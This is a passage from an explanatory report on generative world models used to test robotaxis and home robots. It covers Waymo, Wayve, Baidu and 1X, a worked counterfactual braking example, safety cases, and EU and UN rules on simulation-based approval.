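The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates the camera images and lidar readings that a Waymo robotaxi would record during a drive. Waymo built it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which it trained further to produce lidar data. Because Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied set of videos, Waymo can simulate things its own cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant. Engineers can steer the simulated car, rearrange the road and the other road users, or request a change in words, such as adding snow. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what the robotaxi's sensors would have recorded.

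Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has a similar series of models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates matching video from several cameras for British, American and German streets. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that GAIA-3 can generate dangerous variations of a scene and show the same scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it.

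Two Chinese companies announced world models in autumn 2026. Engineers using HelloWorld, from the robotaxi company Hello, can add a pedestrian crossing the road, change the route of the car in front or switch from day to night, and the model generates matching video and lidar data, according to IT之家's *哈啰Robotaxi发布生成式驾驶世界模型HelloWorld* (2026). Baidu unveiled Apollo World on 3 November, according to Lucia's *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (2026). DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a commentary on the launch, describes a virtual city where cars, cyclists and pedestrians react to the robotaxi and simulated trips run from booking to drop-off.

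1X, which makes the home humanoid robot NEO, uses a world model to predict how a policy will behave before the robot runs it in a home, because testing every policy on real robots would take too long (1X, 2025). In *1X World Model*, Ho, Monas and colleagues estimate that testing one version of a policy takes hundreds to thousands of attempts, and that a single round of training can produce dozens of versions. Testing 30 versions 500 times each would take 15,000 attempts. Their model learns from labelled successes to predict how well an attempt is going, and 1X uses these predictions to score policies.

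| Model | Decision it informs | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Whether the driving software can handle rare events and new places | Example videos, no accuracy figures |
| GAIA-3 | Whether a version of the driving software performs well enough | Claims of a close match with real driving and of fewer rejected tests |
| Apollo World | Whether robotaxis can cope with changing traffic as they enter more cities | Launch announcement |
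| HelloWorld | How the driving software responds to scenes that engineers specify | Launch announcement |
| 1X World Model | Which policies deserve a full test on real robots | Technical paper on scoring policies by predicted success |

Of the driving companies, Wayve makes the most specific claims, but they are hard to assess without more numbers. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies found that simulated tests closely match real driving. This could mean that the simulator ranks versions of the software correctly, or that it also predicts how often each one fails. In the comparisons with real robot arms, world models were much better at ranking than at predicting failure rates.

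Wayve also reports a fivefold drop in the share of synthetic tests it rejects, which could be a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. The remaining rejections could still bias the results. If testers discard implausible videos and the model is especially bad at generating crashes, the tests they keep will make the software look safer than it is.

The rarer an event is, the harder it is to check how well a model simulates it. Waymo can compare a generated junction with many real recordings but has little to compare with a generated tornado. Waymo considers simulations converted from dashcam videos the most realistic and factual because they come from actual footage. By the same reasoning, scenes generated from a written description deserve less trust.

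Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that large simulator models create detailed worlds, while smaller versions of them run the enormous number of simulations that a robust evaluation needs. The accuracy of the smaller versions therefore matters most for a safety claim. As a further safeguard, separate software on the car checks the paths that the main AI model proposes.

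1X has since begun using its world model as a policy too. In *From Video to Action*, the model generates a video of the NEO robot doing a task, and software derives the robot's movements from the video. A test of such a policy inside the same world model would share the model's mistakes.

### Hazards that the tests missed

Waymo's February announcement included a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. In May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded parts of the road. In late June, it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed roadworks on fast roads and keep driving at speed. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a commentary on why world models for driving get stuck at roadworks, describes both recalls.

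The recalls show that a company can simulate a hazard convincingly and still have cars on the road that handle it badly. They don't show that the world model predicted anything wrongly. Waymo may not have tested the affected software on enough flooded roads, or the simulated floods may have been easier to recognise than real ones.

DoNews similarly points out that familiar hazards can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that training did not cover. It argues that companies should focus on turning each real failure into new tests and repairs rather than on generating ever stranger scenes. This seems right, although it means companies can address a failure only after someone has encountered it.

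To repair the fault, engineers also need to know its cause. A car that enters roadworks may have failed to recognise the closure, or recognised it but prioritised avoiding something else. According to the commentary, the result looks much the same in both cases. Engineers could try to distinguish the two causes by replaying the drive in a world model and telling the planning software exactly where the closure is. If the simulated car then stays out, the fault was probably in recognition. If it still drives in, the planning software needs repair.

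### Replaying an incident with one factor changed

This kind of replay is a counterfactual analysis, which is used to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road 22 m ahead. The software takes half a second to react. The car then brakes at 6 m/s² but hits the pedestrian, and investigators want to know whether the delay caused the collision.

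1. They reconstruct the scene from the car's logs, including its speed, its commands, its sensor recordings and the pedestrian's path. They estimate what the logs leave out, such as how slippery the road was.
2. They run the world model with nothing changed. If it does not reproduce the collision, they correct the reconstruction before going on.
3. They remove the half-second delay and keep everything else the same up to that moment.
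4. The model predicts the rest, including how the pedestrian reacts to a car that brakes sooner. If the predictions involve chance, the investigators repeat this step many times.
5. They compare the outcomes with and without the delay.

For a car on a straight road, a simple formula can stand in for the world model:

$$d = v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $d$ is the distance the car needs to stop, $v$ its speed, $\tau$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration. With the delay, the car travels 7.5 m before it brakes and needs another 18.75 m to stop, 26.25 m in all. It has braked for 14.5 m when it reaches the pedestrian, so it is still moving at $\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 14.5}$, or about 7 m/s. Without the delay, it stops after 18.75 m, 3.25 m short of the pedestrian. The investigators would conclude that the delay caused the collision.

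A position error of more than 3.25 m in the wrong direction would reverse this verdict. Step 2 can expose some such errors, because a wrong reconstruction usually also gives the wrong impact speed. Other errors affect only the changed run, so the unchanged replay cannot reveal them:

| What the reconstruction got wrong | True outcome without the delay | Recorded impact speed | Does the unchanged replay reveal the error? |
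|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops 3.25 m short | 7 m/s | – |
| The pedestrian was 18 m away | Hits at 3 m/s | 10 m/s | Yes |
| The car braked at only 5 m/s² | Hits at 2 m/s | 9 m/s | Yes |
| The first 7.5 m of road was slippery and allowed only 3 m/s² | Hits at 2 m/s | 7 m/s | No |

In the last case, the real car had not yet braked on the slippery stretch, so its log contains no evidence of how well the brakes would have worked there. A world model that assumed normal grip would reproduce the accident accurately but incorrectly predict the effect of braking on that stretch.

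The pedestrian's behaviour is even harder to predict. The real collision happened about 1.8 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out, but without the delay the car would have taken 2.5 seconds to stop. The model has to generate the pedestrian's movements for the last 0.7 seconds because no recording of them exists, and people may walk differently in front of a car that is already braking.

Investigators can at least report how likely it is that an error in the predicted gap between car and pedestrian would reverse the verdict. If these errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the chance is about 1.5%. With a standard deviation of 3 m, it is about 14%.

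Nobody can directly check a counterfactual verdict about a single accident, because the same moment cannot happen both with and without the delay. Engineers can run the car many times on a test track with a dummy pedestrian, with and without the delay. These tests show how much the delay matters in similar situations and whether the model predicts the difference correctly on average. They do not exactly reproduce the original pedestrian and road, so the verdict always depends partly on the model.

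Waymo says engineers can use its world model to simulate how a recorded drive would have gone if the car had acted differently. In its example, which is not an accident, the car gave way, and engineers simulate whether it could safely have "driven more confidently". The company writes that older methods, which rebuild a scene from recorded images, break down when the simulated route strays too far from the original, while its learned model stays realistic.

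A world model's images can be realistic and still show the wrong outcome. If the model wrongly predicts that the bolder manoeuvre is safe, engineers may train the cars to stop giving way.

The design of the driving software also affects what investigators can change. Some cars have a separate component that detects pedestrians, so engineers can remove a delay from it. Others use a single AI model to go from camera images to driving decisions, and it may contain no separate delay to remove. At a UN working group in October, Japan listed reproducibility and the search for root causes after accidents among its concerns about single-model systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

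### What a safety case needs from a world model

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A robotaxi company might claim that its car, at 54 km/h on a dry road, stops for any pedestrian who steps out at least 22 m ahead. Its evidence might be 10,000 simulated encounters without a collision. The company then has to explain why those simulations are a good guide to real streets, which depends partly on the accuracy of the world model.

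In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a research fellow at the University of York, doubts that current models can supply what a safety case needs. Zou distinguishes prediction from assurance, which means building justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe. A world model may predict traffic well, but it usually has no explicit statement of the conditions it assumes, the limits of its uncertainty or the behaviour that counts as acceptable. If the safety case assumes good visibility, somebody has to specify how good, and the car has to detect when fog makes the assumption false.

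Zou also draws on Judea Pearl's work on causality, which distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions without learning how a particular loss of visibility changes the risk.

This criticism applies less to the robot's own actions, which a world model takes as input, but the training data can reintroduce the problem. Human drivers brake hard mainly when something is already going wrong, so a model trained on their recordings might associate hard braking with crashes and underestimate its benefits. Recordings that show different actions in the same situation, like the changed movements Xu and colleagues used, reduce this error.

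Zou wants models that represent causes, assumptions and operating limits explicitly, and plans to propose one called a structural causal world model. An assessor would find such a model much easier to examine than a latent state. It is unclear whether anyone can build one that also handles camera images and unpredictable pedestrians.

### The EU rules on simulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what a manufacturer must show before it can use simulation to get a driverless vehicle approved. The regulation is in force, and its latest version is dated 24 March 2026. Its requirements cover any simulation tool that a manufacturer uses to validate automated driving, although they were not written with world models in mind. The table applies the most relevant requirements to a world model.

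| EU requirement | What the developer would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every version used for certification and trace results to it | Archive the trained model and its settings | Frequent updates |
| Measure the variance of random models and allow exact reruns | Run each scene many times and store the random numbers used | Cost of computing |
| Justify the tolerated difference between simulation and reality | Show that position errors are small compared with margins such as 3.25 m | Needs matching tests on real roads or tracks |
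| Search widely for inputs that cause unstable or unrealistic behaviour | Look for vanishing cars and impossible movements | Images can vary in far more ways than a short list of parameters |
| Aim to distinguish chance from lack of knowledge | Estimate epistemic uncertainty, for example with an ensemble | All the networks may share a mistake |
| Validate in enough scenarios for the tool to perform the same way in others | Show that accuracy carries over to new scenes | Learned models often get worse in unfamiliar situations |

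The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Engineers can often justify using a braking equation at speeds between those they tested, because they understand the physics. They have no comparable reason to expect that a world model accurate for adults crossing in daylight will be accurate for a child running out at night.

The regulation also requires safety margins that reflect the uncertainty of the results. If 95% of the model's errors in the final gap between car and pedestrian are smaller than 4 m, a cautious manufacturer could require every simulated stop to leave at least 4 m. The simulated car that stopped 3.25 m short of the pedestrian would then fail the test.

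Manufacturers have to document all this in a "simulation handbook", and the approval authority may check the complete tool with physical tests. Manufacturers must also explain why they trust any outside product they rely on. A company that built its simulator on a general video model, as Waymo did with Genie 3, would have to justify trusting a model trained on videos the company did not collect.

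The EU's rules on simulation have not changed much since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for cars that park themselves but left the part on simulation as it was. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) now allows such cars to be approved for production in unlimited numbers. Robotaxis are still limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

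### The UN rules are not yet in force

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists requirements such as audited safety management, credible test environments (including virtual ones), monitoring after release and data recorders. The recorders should help incident analysis, since a replay of an incident can only start from what the car has stored.

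The same rules come in two legal forms. One, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept each other's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, which matches the January date a UN official gives in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

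The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put the regulation into effect through its own rules. The US road safety agency is separately collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

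A Japanese representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but without a fixed accuracy score, assessors will have to judge for themselves whether an argument based on generated scenes is convincing.

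The details are still under discussion. A proposal from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In October, the European Commission presented a list of further work on credibility and testing, including how to generate evidence and judge whether tests are suitable for a safety case.

The EU and UN rules cover only road vehicles, so they don't apply to a humanoid such as NEO, even though it works closer to people than a car does.

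### Road records and experiments

A fleet encounters far more situations than any experiment. Waymo reports nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, while the filter for the bag of sweets was tested on 15 lifts with each policy. If a particular kind of injury never happened in 200 million miles, its rate would probably be below 1.5 per 100 million miles, assuming the software and driving conditions stayed the same. But companies update the software and move into new cities, so the older miles are weaker evidence about the current cars.

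Near misses can provide earlier warnings because they are more common than crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator could use such signs to notice that an update has made its cars riskier before anyone is hurt.

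Road records are much less informative about the world model itself. If Waymo's cars crash less often next year, the reason could be better simulation, better sensors, onboard checks or easier routes. Nobody runs half of a robotaxi fleet on software developed without a world model for comparison. Researchers can make that comparison in a laboratory, as Li did by testing a humanoid's filters with and without a world model. They can also repeat a scene and stage actions that a checker would have blocked.

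Such experiments cover only the hazards that researchers thought to include. In Europe, manufacturers must show in a yearly report that their vehicles perform on the road consistently with the safety assessment made before release. The European Commission also requires them to report serious collisions without delay and to describe newly discovered kinds of dangerous scene. If a world model helped a car pass its assessment, these reports would provide a record of real failures to check the model against, including failures in scenes it had never generated.
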